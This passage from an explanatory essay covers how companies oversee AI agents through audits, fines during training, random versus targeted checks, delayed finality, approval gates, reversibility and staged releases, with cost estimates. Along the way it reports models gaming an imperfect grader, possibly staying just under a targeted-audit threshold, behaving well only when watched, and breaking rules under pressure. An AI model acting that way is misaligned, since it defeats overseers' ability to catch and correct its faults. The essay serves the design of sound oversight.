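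Penalties have a more direct effect during training, where they change the model itself. In *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained one model to write code and another to audit it. They say a model has an "incentive" only in the sense that training makes a behaviour more likely. Heavier penalties can deter violations, but they also weaken the auditor's incentive to look for them. The researchers therefore kept adjusting the rewards for both models, and got 52% fewer coding hallucinations than with their best alternative.

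Becker's theory predicts that a rare, heavy fine deters as well as a frequent, light one if the expected fine is the same. Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, tested this on a small model that was learning to please an imperfect automatic grader. Audits replaced some of the grades with those of a better grader and added a fine if the first grade had been much too generous. Other models then judged how often the trained model's answers beat those it gave before this training:

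| Chance of an audit | Size of fine | Share of comparisons won |
|---|---|---|
| No audits | none | 66.6% |
| 2% | 50 | 67.2% |
| 20% | 5 | 71.4% |

Frequent, light fines worked better than a few huge ones, probably in part because huge fines make training erratic. This mechanism differs from a person's fear of being caught. Random audits improved the answers about as much per audit as targeted ones did. The model may also have learned to stay just below the threshold for a targeted audit, but the evidence is slight and could be due to chance. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) recommends adding random audits to targeted ones so that agents can't learn to behave well only when they expect scrutiny.

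A company that rents a finished model usually can't retrain it after each audit, but it can change the agent's instructions, tools and limits, or penalise the vendor. Audits therefore mainly deter the people and firms responsible for an agent, and the agent improves only if someone acts on the findings.

### One fault in many copies

Correcting an AI can be much more efficient than correcting people. If 1,000 copies of an agent misread a rule, a single change to their shared instructions may fix them all, whereas auditors who correct one clerk's misreading may still have to correct different mistakes by the other clerks.

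Suppose all 10 of the company's daily faults have the same cause, and a new cause appears every 30 days. A 5% audit with a 90% catch rate finds the first fault after an average of 22 faulty plans, or just over two days. If the company fixes the cause at once, it has no more faults until the next cause appears. Over the 30 days, the audit costs $75,000 and approval costs $1.5 million. Approvers would find the cause sooner, usually on the first faulty plan, but they would still have to read 10,000 plans a day. Approval is cheaper only if each faulty plan does more than about $65,000 of harm, compared with $6,250 if nobody learns from the audit.

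If the company can also search its records for the earlier faulty plans and undo 90% of their harm, the threshold rises to about $650,000. These figures hold only if the company finds the real cause and fixes it without creating another. They don't apply to unrelated mistakes, each of which needs its own correction.

Shared faults also let an agent do more harm between audits. A clerk who misunderstands a new refund rule might make 50 mistakes by the next morning, but an agent that handles every refund could make thousands. Different models can share a weakness too. When Okamoto and her colleagues stated the rule less firmly, mentioned a small fine and had an employee plead an urgent deadline, compliance fell to 9% or less in all twelve models. Replacing one model with another, or using one to check another, might not have helped.

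### Giving reviewers more time

A company can lengthen the recovery window by delaying when an action becomes final (*delayed finality*). It might hold outgoing emails for an hour, send supplier payments once a day, or keep deleted records for a month. The agent can carry on as if the action were complete, and the action takes effect unless someone stops it.

Delay helps only if someone looks for errors in the meantime. With a 5% audit and silent errors, the company would gain almost nothing from it, since most faulty emails would leave the outbox unread an hour later. If an automatic test as accurate as the one for duplicate payments checked every held plan instead, staff would read the roughly 109 plans it flagged each day, at a cost of about $550. If they recognised 80% of the faults they read, the company would stop 72% of faulty plans, compared with 80% for $50,000 under full approval.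 The test would still miss any kind of fault that nobody had thought to test for.

If nobody responds to a request to approve one of the riskiest actions, the system should probably refuse it. *Right to History* (2026) describes a system that holds any action matching a rule, such as a write to a particular file, until a person answers. The agent can continue with other work in the meantime. If nobody answers before a deadline, the system rejects the action. Apache's programmers instead treated silence as consent for some changes. That default suits work that is easy to reverse. For other work, refusal is the better default as long as a late action does less harm than a wrong one.

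The company can sort plans this way before they run because, according to *Revisable by Design* (2026), how much of a task an agent can reverse depends on the tools it uses. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) proposes that permission for an action should also specify how to compensate for it, and that actions with no remedy should need explicit permission. It warns that reversing one agent's work is harder when other agents have acted at the same time. Waghmare and Sufi add that an action can do serious harm before anyone compensates for it.

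Few agent designs include a way to undo the agent's actions. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep memories between tasks, found that only 27 of 435 publications included a way to reverse earlier work. Even fewer included a way to undo effects on the outside world, such as payments.

A *staged release* limits how much harm a new version of an agent can do before auditors report. A company could run 100 of the new version's plans, audit them all, and wait for the results before moving to 1,000 and then 10,000. If 5% of the plans are faulty and auditors recognise 90% of the faults, they have a 99% chance of catching at least one in the first 100 plans, by which point about five faulty plans will have run. In Christiano's terms, the small first stage lowers *k*, the number of decisions the agent makes before anyone can correct it.

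A staged release works less well for rare faults. A fault that occurs in one plan in 10,000 has only a 1% chance of appearing in the first 100. A staged release also doesn't help much with slow harm, because the company may reach the last stage before a customer from the first stage discovers anything wrong.
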